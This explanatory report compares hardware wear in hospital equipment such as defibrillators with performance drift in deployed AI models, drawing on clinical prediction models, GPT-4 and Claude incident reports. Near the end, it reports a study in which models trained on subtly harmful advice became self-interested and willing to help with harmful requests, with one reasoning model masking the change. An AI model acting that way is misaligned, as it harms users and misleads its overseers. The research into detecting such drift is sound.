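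Nowlan and Heap concluded that a policy based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", as quoted in WBDG, a guide to building design. Their argument applies to replacing parts by age, though some parts, such as batteries, do wear out. Their program still included four kinds of scheduled task, which Chemical Processing's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* lists. One is to inspect for failures that have already happened but that the operators can't see. Measuring a defibrillator's shock is a task of that kind.

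An older and stronger objection is that maintenance can cause breakdowns. The biologist C. H. Waddington advised the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command during the Second World War. *The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) reproduces his data on bomber repairs. Waddington counted the repairs in each 10 hours of flying after a scheduled inspection. The number was highest soon after the inspection, then fell, and did not rise again as the next inspection approached at about 50 hours. He concluded that "inspection tends to increase breakdowns" by disturbing aircraft that had been working well enough.

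If inspections prevented breakdowns, repairs should have been rarest just after an inspection, but they weren't. Some of the early repairs may have been for faults that the mechanics had noticed and put off, or that crews watched for more closely in a freshly serviced aircraft.

In a popular version of the story, the maintenance changes also led to a huge increase in flying. Ignizio writes that they enlarged the effective fleet by more than 60 percent, and AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, also links the gain to less frequent maintenance. The official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), gives a different cause for a similar gain.

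In a trial with No. 502 Squadron, scientists kept the mechanics busy by adding flights until one aircraft was always waiting for a mechanic. In three of the five months, the squadron flew 61 percent more per aircraft than its previous best. According to the Air Ministry, the increase came largely from planning the flying, and the maintenance organization hardly changed. If this is where the popular figure comes from, it isn't evidence that fewer inspections made aircraft more reliable.

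In hospitals, Wang found that failures caused by servicing were typically well under 1 percent of the codes his teams recorded. That would make the problem much smaller than in Waddington's bombers, but the figure depends on technicians reporting mistakes, and Wang says very few are willing to report their own. Waddington's method avoids this weakness because it needs only the dates of inspections and repairs. A hospital could make the same plot from its equipment register by counting the repairs in each week after a scheduled visit. If repairs cluster in the first few weeks, the visits may be causing some of them.

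### How often missed maintenance harms patients

Even a rare fault may justify a maintenance visit if it can kill someone. Estimates of how often poor maintenance harms patients are low, but their sources are weak. *Maintenance-related incidents for medical devices are being reported more worldwide* (Fischer, 2022) covers a conference session at which Wang and two other experts compared national figures. The US had between 18 and 172 reported maintenance-related incidents a year from 1977 to 2018, depending on the source. Germany recorded 603 incidents related to servicing from 2005 to 2016, and poor maintenance led to three deaths. Scotland recorded 18 reports and no deaths from 2014 to 2019.

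Fischer reports that American doctors may hold back reports for fear of lawsuits, and that manufacturers' reports to the FDA tend to blame users. The Scottish researchers had to file a freedom of information request and, according to Fischer, received very limited data, covering only the question they had asked. In 2018 the FDA found existing device reports too unreliable to show whether poor servicing was a widespread danger.

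Wang and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by investigating incidents themselves. Over ten years they examined 518 patient incidents and close calls that someone had blamed on equipment failure, and traced only six to a technician's mistake. This is better evidence than a count of official reports, because they looked for the cause of each case. But it covers mistakes made during servicing, so it doesn't measure how many patients were harmed because nobody had tested a device. Wang also works in the industry whose safety record he was assessing.

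Hidden failures are especially likely to be missing from any such count. Many patients whose hearts stop die even when the defibrillator works. If a defibrillator delivers half the energy it should and the patient dies, the staff have no obvious reason to suspect the device. The next inspection may find the fault months later, when nobody connects it with the death.

Elsewhere in 24x7, Wang argues that use errors, which include poor communication and confusing design, cause most patient incidents involving equipment. He would therefore move staff time from unnecessary maintenance to helping people choose and use equipment. This is sensible if the maintenance is unnecessary, but incident reports alone can't establish that, because they undercount the failures that only a test can find.

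### Whether few faults mean that the schedule works

Scheduled maintenance may find few faults because earlier maintenance prevented them. If technicians replace batteries before they fail, the next visit will find few dead ones. A hospital that stopped the visits because they found so few would soon have more dead batteries.

Iadanza and colleagues cite a good defense of preventive maintenance, a comparison of several hospitals by Wang's group. Hospitals with more frequent scheduled maintenance had fewer battery failures. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as the age of their equipment, but one would expect this result because batteries wear out.

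The defense is weaker for performance inspections, which don't prevent failures. If yearly inspections find few hidden failures, few must develop in those devices each year, with or without inspection. Stopping the inspections could still be a mistake, because those few failures would build up year after year, as they may have done in Istanbul.

Wang compares evidence-based maintenance to randomized drug trials, but the hospitals that use it usually haven't assigned maintenance schedules at random. In Ottawa, for example, the plan was to lengthen the maintenance interval for all the pacemakers and then track the failure codes. If failures rose afterward, the cause might be the longer interval, a bad batch of parts or the pacemakers being a year older.

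A real trial would randomly assign half of several thousand defibrillators to a maintenance visit every six months and the other half to a visit every year. Technicians would do the same work at each visit, record every fault however it was found, and test every device at the end. The main result would be the number of new faults per device per year. The figures below are invented to show how to read that result.

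| What the visits do | New faults a year per 1,000 devices, with two visits | With one visit |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent faults | 20 | 30 |
| Only find faults | 20 | 20 |
| Cause faults | 20 | 15 |

Counting faults per visit would be misleading. If visits only find faults, devices on the yearly schedule have twice as long to develop one between visits, so a visit would find a fault in 2 percent of them, compared with 1 percent on the six-month schedule. A hospital that switched to the yearly schedule could conclude that its devices had become less reliable, even though they were failing at the same rate as before. The yearly schedule would still leave a weak defibrillator on the ward for longer.

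The trial would need about 3,800 defibrillators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 faults per 1,000 devices a year. Careggi has 410, so about 19 hospitals of its size would have to take part for a year and use the same cause codes.

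## How the performance of deployed AI changes over time

The hospital in Florence could count its defibrillator failures because its technicians had kept five years of service records. No comparable records exist for AI. Researchers have instead followed individual systems in use or tested old models on newer data. Some models' performance barely changed in nine years, while others got much worse within a month, though the results also depend on what the researchers measured.

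### Good rankings and wrong risks

Many hospital models give each patient a percentage risk. Over time, such a model can rank patients less accurately, which lowers its AUROC, or its percentages can stop matching how often the outcome occurs, which is a loss of *calibration*. Suppose a model predicts 60 cases of kidney injury among 1,000 patients, and 60 occur. Some years later, better care has cut the number to 40, but the model still predicts 60. If the same kinds of patients are still most at risk, the AUROC stays the same, but the model overstates the risk by half.

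*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven kinds of model for predicting hospital-acquired kidney injury and death within 30 days of admission, using admissions to hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). All seven continued to rank patients well but lost calibration as the patients changed. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks lost less calibration than the regression models. So two hospitals with identical patients might need to correct their models at different times if they use different kinds of model.

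Later studies mostly agree that a model's ranking of people by risk stays accurate longer than the probabilities it predicts. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) trained a model on a 2016 US health survey to predict severe tooth loss, then ran it unchanged on surveys up to 2024. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. But for every 100 cases the model predicted in 2024, only 79 occurred, compared with 101 in 2016.

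A model's ability to rank patients by risk can last even longer. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) covers public hospitals in Hong Kong. The researchers trained a separate version of a model to predict deaths in intensive care on each year's data from 2008 to 2017, then tested every version on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data, a difference of less than 0.03 over nine years. The version trained on 2013 data did best. The researchers didn't use this test to check calibration, which may have changed more.

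A loss of calibration doesn't always matter to patients. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. The AUROC did not change significantly over the years, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The researchers estimated that these shifts did not affect whether doctors who acted on the predictions would do more good than harm.

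The clearest gradual decline in live systems is in the four that Kopanitsa followed, which kept the same models and alert limits throughout.

| System predicts | AUROC at validation | AUROC after six months | Calibration slope at validation | Slope in first six months | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
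| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. The first two systems lost the most calibration and had the largest increase in missing inputs, especially recent vital signs and laboratory results that weren't ready when the model ran. Changes in patients' ages and other demographics had little connection with the decline.

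Some of this loss may have been there from the first day, because a model in live use gets less complete data than it had in validation. But a loss present from the start can't easily explain why the slopes kept falling after the first six months. Kopanitsa excluded systems that were retrained or adjusted during the study, so the results describe models that nobody was maintaining.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports that the AUROC of a model that predicts death after surgery fell modestly when the model went live, though performance remained high. The original data included outpatients having surgery, but the live test was on inpatients, so the drop may reflect the change in patients more than the passage of time.

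### Whether models age on their own

The most quoted figure on this subject is that 91 percent of models get worse with time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which calls the process "AI aging". The researchers trained four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets from weather stations, airports, stock markets and hospital waiting rooms, which gave 128 combinations.

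For each combination they simulated 20,000 deployments. They trained the model on one year of data ending at a random date *t*, then measured its average squared error (MSE) on new data *d* days later. The measure of aging was

relative error = MSE(*t* + *d*) / MSE(*t*)

A model whose average squared error was 4 when new and 6 a year later has a relative error of 1.5. Vela and colleagues found that the error grew in 91 percent of the combinations. In some it rose slowly, while in others the model worked well for a year or more and then quickly got much worse, although the data had not changed abruptly. Some models' typical error stayed low while their worst errors grew.

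The choice of model mattered here too. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data alone can't explain aging. This is reasonable if it means that some models cope with a given change better than others. But a fixed model gives the same answers to the same inputs, so it doesn't deteriorate if the world around it stays the same.

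The 91 percent is also a poor guide to AI in general. Of the 32 datasets, 15 concerned flight delays, 11 concerned stock prices and only 4 came from hospitals. Old models are especially likely to do badly on stock prices. A random forest, for instance, can't predict a price higher than any in its training data, so it will fail on a stock that keeps rising. The figure also includes combinations that got only slightly worse.

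### The Epic sepsis model

Most of the best-known failure of a deployed hospital model probably wasn't drift, though it is often described that way. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers, including a team at the University of Michigan in 2021, then tested it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several of these tests, the model ranked patients poorly and misjudged their risk.

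One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the alert adds little information. The results were still poor in two county emergency departments in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that alerts there caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases within a six-hour window and the median warning time was zero minutes.

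These tests don't show that the model got worse, because no one had measured it in those hospitals when it was new. It may have been about as bad on its first day. If a hospital had run an acceptance test in 2018, it might never have switched the model on.

The model's behavior did change suddenly in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first case to 21 percent three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 because nurses were getting too many.

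Part of the jump came from a change in who was in the hospital. Hospitals had canceled planned surgery, and the number of inpatients fell by 35 percent. If the same 953 patients a day had set off alerts among the 6,634 who remained, the share would have risen to 14 percent with no increase in alerts. But the number rose to 1,363, perhaps because Covid-19 made many patients seriously ill in ways that resemble sepsis. The workload rose suddenly, but the researchers didn't check how many of the alerts were right, so it's unclear whether accuracy fell.

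Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which it tunes to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one's from 0.82 to 0.92. Even so, when they set the new version to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's alert threshold. In August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the old version.

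### A stable score with less reliable flags

The largest recent study found no significant drift for two years and then a clear drop in performance. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues examined a VA score that estimates a veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. They recalculated the score for more than 5 million veterans a year, using the original formula throughout, and looked at the 10 percent with the highest scores.

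Among scores from December 2016, 18.3 percent of these flags were right, meaning that the veteran was hospitalized or died. The figure was about the same for December 2018 but had fallen to 14.3 percent by December 2020, while the AUROC remained stable. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant 18,288 more false alarms a year than at the start.

The score seems to have stayed about as good at identifying veterans who would be hospitalized or die. It flagged about 48 percent of them at both the start and the end. But the share of all veterans with one of those outcomes fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. The score always flags the highest-scoring tenth of veterans, so if there are a fifth fewer cases to find, roughly a fifth fewer of its flags will be correct. The brain-bleed tool had the same problem when bleeds became rarer.

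Kolla and colleagues link the drop to the pandemic, which kept many people away from hospitals. That fits the later part of the drop, but the share of correct flags had already fallen from 18.4 to 15.7 percent for scores from December 2019. The 90-day follow-up for those scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt American hospitals. The study's separate periods, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020, leave out this step, which was the biggest in the decline. Something else probably contributed, such as a change in how the VA recorded hospital stays.

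Besides wasting effort, the false alarms could distort a measure of clinics' care. VA offices track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. By the end of the study, 86 percent of the "high-risk" group had neither gone into the hospital nor died within 90 days, up from 82 percent two years earlier. A clinic's result on this measure could therefore get worse or better because the group had changed, even if its care stayed the same.

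*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern in another model, which was trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would need a bed. In simulated use on patients from 2018 to 2023, the model averaged an AUROC of 0.875, slightly above its result in training, and got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022. Its forecast of beds needed each day was much less accurate than in training, with the average error rising from almost zero to 7.4. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

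### When a hospital uses the same model on more people

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days. From January 2018 to March 2022, its predictions stayed close to what happened, with a possible slight overestimate in the last year. Improvements in the hospital's care could also explain why fewer patients returned than predicted.

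The other model estimates the risk that a patient will think about or attempt suicide in the next 30 days. During its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt. In February 2021 the number rose to 136 because the hospital had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients, in whom suicidal thoughts and attempts were rarer. In the original group the number was about 22, so the model's performance on those patients had hardly changed.

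If the hospital had looked only at the overall figure, it might have retrained a working model. It could have identified the cause at once from a register entry that recorded which patients the model was for and when that changed.

### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

General-purpose language models change differently, because their developers keep replacing them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. They gave each version 500 prime and 500 composite numbers and asked it to think step by step about whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 percent.

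The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its steps. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called nearly every number composite. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored only 60 percent, so most of its advantage over the June version came from following that instruction. GPT-4's accuracy on a second kind of math problem also fell, from 84 to 35 percent, but it improved on questions that required combining several facts.

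In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a change in behavior isn't a loss of ability. Developers give a model its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, then adjust its behavior cheaply and often. The study's original test used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that neither version could really do the task, and that the March version had scored higher because the original test contained only primes.

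Chen and colleagues' revised test, in which half the numbers were composite, answers only part of this objection. They drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67 percent of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 percent, the same as GPT-4 in March. A score of 84 percent therefore doesn't require much ability to test for primes, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a rule.

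The objection matters less to a company that has built a product on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that if the company's software depends on answers in a certain form, a change in behavior can break it just as thoroughly as a loss of ability. Unlike a loss of ability, though, a change in behavior may be reversible by rewording the instructions. Not every change was large. Chen and colleagues mention another project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found mostly shifts below 5 percent on common tests.

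### Six faults in Claude

A language model can also get worse without being retrained. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two unusually detailed accounts of this: *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026), which is about its coding tool.

| What went wrong | Dates | What users got |
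|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Aug. 5 to Sept. 4, 2025 | Worse answers, for 16% of requests to one model at the peak |
| Staff misconfigured some servers | Aug. 25 to Sept. 2, 2025 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| New code exposed an old fault in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips | Late Aug. to Sept. 12, 2025 | Answers in which the likeliest next word had sometimes dropped out |
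| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | A coding tool that seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Anthropic told the model to keep its answers short | April 16 to April 20, 2026 | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

All six faults began with a change someone made, and each was sudden for the users it affected. To the public they looked like a slow, patchy decline because they hit different users at different times. The 2025 misrouting at first affected 0.8 percent of requests and jumped only when Anthropic changed how it distributed requests across its servers on August 29. A user whose first message went to a wrong server usually stayed there, so some people had repeated problems while their colleagues noticed nothing.

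Anthropic was running evaluations throughout, but the ones in 2025 "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", as quoted in Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One reason the company gave, which would apply to many tests, is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

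The tests were also unlikely to reveal the fault because it affected too few requests. Suppose a developer runs 500 coding tasks and the model normally solves 80 percent of them. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the fault reaches about 4 tasks. Even at the peak of 16 percent, it reaches 80, and if it causes the model to fail one in ten of those, the score drops by 1.6 points. The standard error of the score is about 1.8 points, so the drop would not stand out from chance variation. If the test requests never pass through the faulty servers, the score doesn't drop at all.

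Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers, and it added a test for unexpected characters. Some engineers saw a more basic gap. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. A direct test of the code that picks the next word would have used far fewer resources than 500 coding tasks, and would probably have been better at finding that fault.

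The 2026 faults are harder to excuse on those grounds, because Anthropic did test the changes. It tested the instruction to keep answers short over several weeks and saw no decline. The 3 percent drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only after a user left a session idle for an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

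In both 2025 and 2026, users complained before Anthropic's tests found anything. The company's status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), thanked them for reports that helped it isolate the faults. In 2026, the company took weeks to distinguish reports of the problems from the usual complaints. Both accounts come from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that critics said the company had been slow to tell customers about the 2026 problems, and that the company denied any lack of openness. Other developers may have had similar faults and said less about them.

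### Telling drift from noise

Outsiders can test a model only by asking it questions, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much an unchanged model's answers vary by giving each prompt to two models 20 or 30 times. Without such a baseline, a tester can't tell whether a difference between a model's answers in March and June reflects a change in the model or chance.

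Few studies measure how often a model's answers change when the same version is asked the same question again. Kaplan (2026) reviews the field in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and finds that Chen and colleagues came closest. When they asked the same version again, its answer changed 2.8 or 7.0 percent of the time. Between March and June, 68 percent of GPT-4's answers to one kind of math problem changed, far too many to be noise.

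*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis et al., 2026), which tested how chatbots behave in conversations that could feed a user's delusions, reports another sudden change. It compared ChatGPT-5's behavior through OpenAI's API in early October with published results from mid-August, soon after the model's launch, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. Both tests used the same model name, but as Kaplan notes, a developer can attach a new version to an old name.

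ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both tests, so the change in ChatGPT-5 probably didn't come from a difference in method, even though different people ran the tests. ChatGPT-4o served as a rough control, much as a water phantom that still measures zero on a CT scanner suggests that a change in a patient's scan is not a scanner error. Two test dates aren't enough to tell whether ChatGPT-5 changed in one step or several.

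Kaplan's method resembles the way a laboratory checks a scale. The first step is a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from the same model and should find no difference. The next step is to create drift of a known size by training copies of a model on medical advice in which none, some or all of the answers are subtly harmful. If the method can't detect the copy with the most harmful training, it won't detect a milder change in real use.

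With 30 questions on each trait, each worded six ways, the method detected shifts of a few percentage points, which is adequate for common behavior but far too coarse for rare behavior. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which harmful answers rise from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. By the standard sample-size formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise would require about 4,000 answers from each version.

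The two small models that Kaplan trained on harmful advice became more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. One of them reasons before it answers, and its answers looked normal until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. Companies change how much a model reasons to save time and money. Anthropic lowered this setting for its coding tool in March 2026, though nothing suggests that its models had a hidden fault of this kind. A buyer who tests a model at one reasoning setting should test it again before using another.

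### What the patterns mean for when to test

Scheduled re-evaluation works best for gradual losses of performance. The tooth-loss model's overestimate developed over eight years, and a yearly calibration check would have caught it much earlier. Kopanitsa's systems needed more frequent checks, since two of them had lost noticeable calibration within six months. A yearly test would probably miss faults like Claude's. The longest of the six lasted 34 days, so a test on one fixed day a year would have had about a 9 percent chance of falling within that period, and it might still not have detected the fault. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, concluded that hospitals should respond to periods of rapid drift instead of updating models only once or twice a year.

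The case for change-triggered tests is stronger, at least for general-purpose models. The jump at Vanderbilt, the new behavior of GPT-4 and all six faults in Claude came after someone decided to change something. But the triggers have to include much more than a new version of the model. Vanderbilt changed which patients it used the model on, and Anthropic made changes to servers, default settings and one line of instructions. The tests must also be able to find the fault. Anthropic's could not in April 2026, and neither could OpenAI's for the GPT-4o update a year earlier. The losses in performance that came with missing data or fewer hospital stays had no release or announcement to trigger a test.

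Continuous monitoring would have worked best during the pandemic. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9 to 11 percent in the first week after the first Covid-19 case and reached 15 percent in the second week. Michigan's nurses took between three and four weeks to persuade the hospital to pause the alerts, and a control chart could well have raised an alarm sooner. The same chart would not have helped with the VA's score, which always flags the top 10 percent of veterans, so the number of flags stays the same however many of them are wrong. To see the problem, the VA would have had to wait 90 days and count the veterans who had been hospitalized or died.

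## Whether model drift is comparable to hardware wear

People often say that a model "ages" or "decays", like a battery. If the comparison holds, a hospital could give its AI tools a service interval, as it does for batteries. Otherwise, it needs another reason to test them on a schedule. The table compares defibrillator wear with model drift, property by property.

| Property | Wear in a defibrillator | Drift in an AI model |
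|---|---|---|
| What changes | The device | Usually the patients, inputs or users around a fixed model; sometimes the software |
| What drives it | Use and age | Outside events and people's decisions; for some agents, use |
| Forecast from hours of use | Possible for batteries, but not for most electronics | Rarely; years since training are a rough guide |
| How many copies fail together | Usually one, unless a design or a batch of parts is faulty | Every copy after a bad update; one site after a local change |
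| What repair does | Restores the original specification | Retraining makes a new model, which needs a new acceptance test |
| Whether it can improve by itself | Hardly ever | Yes |

### What changes and why

A defibrillator whose shock has fallen from 150 joules to 115 is faulty and will deliver 115 joules on any ward. Model drift usually comes from a change in the cases the model sees. When bleeds became half as common at the hospital with the brain-bleed tool, the share of correct flags fell from two-thirds to less than half, although the tool had not changed. At another hospital, where 10 percent of scans still showed a bleed, two-thirds of the same tool's flags would be correct.

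Software engineers can state this formally. For Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a deployed system is a configuration *c*, which includes its code, data, model, instructions and computing environment. Its specification *S* consists of test cases, measures and a pass mark for each measure, and A(*S*) is the set of configurations that pass. The goal of maintenance is that at every time *t*,

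*c*ₜ ∈ A(*S*ₜ)

A system can pass at acceptance and fail a year later with the same *c*, because the data it receives have changed. If the hospital wants at least 60 percent of flags to be right, the brain-bleed tool passed at acceptance and failed a year later in this way. By contrast, a technician testing a defibrillator can treat the specification as fixed and look only for changes in the device.

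Running a model doesn't damage it either. After a million scans, the brain-bleed tool's file is identical to the one the vendor delivered, whereas a battery loses a little capacity with each charge.

The hardware that a model depends on does wear in the ordinary way, however, even if the first symptom is a less accurate AI. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that neural networks lose accuracy on aging chips mainly because of bit flips, in which a circuit turns a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, during a multiplication. *Machines that know they are aging* (2026) simulates an autonomous marine vehicle that performs well early in a long mission, then steadily worse as its battery and sensors wear, because its AI still plans as if they were new.

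### Forecasts and copies

The best evidence that models age on a timetable comes from comparing old models with new ones on the same patients. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) does this for models that predict suicide risk, and defines a model's aging as

(AUROC of a new model − AUROC of the old model) / AUROC of the new model

After eight years, models trained by two of the methods had lost more than 17 percent. Those trained by a third method, designed to withstand drift, had lost about 8 percent, and those trained by a fourth about 5 percent. By the same measure, the intensive care model in Hong Kong lost about 3 percent in nine years. So a model's age gives some indication of its likely decline, but not enough to set a replacement date.

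This kind of aging also doesn't depend on hours of use. A model left switched off for eight years would have lost just as much. Hardware isn't always more predictable, though, since the Florence hospital found no clear link between age and failure across its equipment.

The bigger difference is how many copies fail together. If a hospital group has 400 defibrillators, each with a 2 percent chance of developing a fault in a year, about 8 will develop one, usually between 3 and 13, and staff can borrow a good one from the next ward. If 400 hospitals run the same AI model, and the vendor has a 2 percent chance of releasing a bad update in any year, the average is also 8 faulty copies a year, but in most years there will be none, and about once in 50 years there will be 400.

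When that happens, the copy at the next hospital is no use as a backup. But a thorough test of one copy also tests the update for all 400. Both patterns have exceptions, since a bad batch of batteries can disable many defibrillators and a new scanner can affect only one hospital's copy of a model.

### What repair restores

The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) distinguishes servicing, which returns a device to the manufacturer's original safety and performance specifications, from remanufacturing, which significantly changes those specifications or the device's intended use. Whoever remanufactures a device generally takes on a manufacturer's legal duties.

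Replacing a defibrillator's battery with the same type is servicing, but the FDA says many software changes are likely to be remanufacturing. For hardware, the FDA recommends a risk assessment to distinguish servicing from remanufacturing. It doesn't use that method for software because "the probability of a software failure cannot be determined using traditional statistical methods". Instead, it lists software work that probably isn't remanufacturing, such as installing the manufacturer's own updates or returning to an earlier configuration.

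A hospital that retrained the brain-bleed tool on its own scans would therefore probably be remanufacturing it. Installing a version the vendor had retrained would probably not count as remanufacturing. This distinction determines only who is legally responsible. Either way, the hospital would have a model it had never tested, so it would need a new acceptance test.

Going back to an earlier version of a model restores its original specification exactly, which helps if an update caused the problem. If the model drifted because the patients changed, an earlier version won't help because the model still meets its original specification.

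### A scale, a reagent and an obsolete defibrillator

Some problems with hospital equipment are closer to model drift than wear is. Measuring instruments, for example, can lose their calibration. Electropedia's *drift* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's dictionary, describes a change in an instrument's reading that is generally slow and continuous but "not necessarily in the same direction". A scale can therefore become less accurate and then more accurate again, as a model can.

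Suppose a scale for newborns reads 2 percent high at every weight, so that a 3 kg test weight reads 3.06 kg. The technician can correct it by dividing each reading by 1.02. Staff can correct some models in the same way. If a model predicts 60 cases of kidney injury and only 40 occur, multiplying its risks by two-thirds makes the total right. The comparison fits models, like the one for tooth loss, that still rank patients well but give the wrong percentages.

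Model drift and hardware wear usually have different causes. In the shared vocabulary of measurement science, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *instrumental drift* to exclude any change in the quantity being measured. When a scale drifts, for example, the scale has changed and the test weight hasn't. With most models, the model stays the same and what it measures changes, so most of what AI researchers call drift isn't drift in this sense. A corrected scale is therefore right in every hospital, but a model corrected for one hospital's patients may be wrong for another's.

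Sudden drift is more like what happens when a laboratory analyzer gets a new batch of *reagent*, the chemical that reacts with the substance being measured. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at a hospital in Nanjing, China. In November 2017, staff started using a new batch of reagent for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, without first checking it against the old one.

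Results for the laboratory's control samples, which have known values, changed by 1 percent or less. But when staff tested 20 patients' blood with both batches, the new one gave results 34 percent higher on average. One patient's result rose from 52 to 121 micromoles per liter. The median for all patients that day was 102, though it had stayed between 61 and 70 for the previous month. Staff noticed that several results didn't fit the patients' symptoms and retested all 360 patients before reporting anything.

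The laboratory's usual check might have caught the problem sooner. Staff test samples from five patients with both batches and accept the new batch if at least four of the results differ by less than a set limit, which was 12 percent for creatinine. Ten of the 20 patients' results differed by more than that. If staff had picked five of those 20 samples at random, the check would have had about an 85 percent chance of rejecting the batch. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* also advises staff to test a new batch on patients' samples before using it, rather than rely on control material alone.

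The reagent comparison fits drift that follows a new version or a new supplier, as when a vendor replaces the language model inside a tool that drafts radiology reports. It is imperfect because every box of reagent has a batch number, while a model may change without a change of name. The comparison also doesn't cover changes in the patients, such as a rise in their average age or a new disease, because a new reagent changes only the analyzer.

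A model that has fallen behind a change in what counts as a good answer is most like a medical device that still works but is outdated. Older defibrillators send current through the chest in only one direction. One of these may still deliver exactly the specified energy and pass every inspection, but hospitals have switched to biphasic models, which send current in both directions. The computer scientist David Parnas gives a software example in *Software Aging* (1994). His first program, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would use it.

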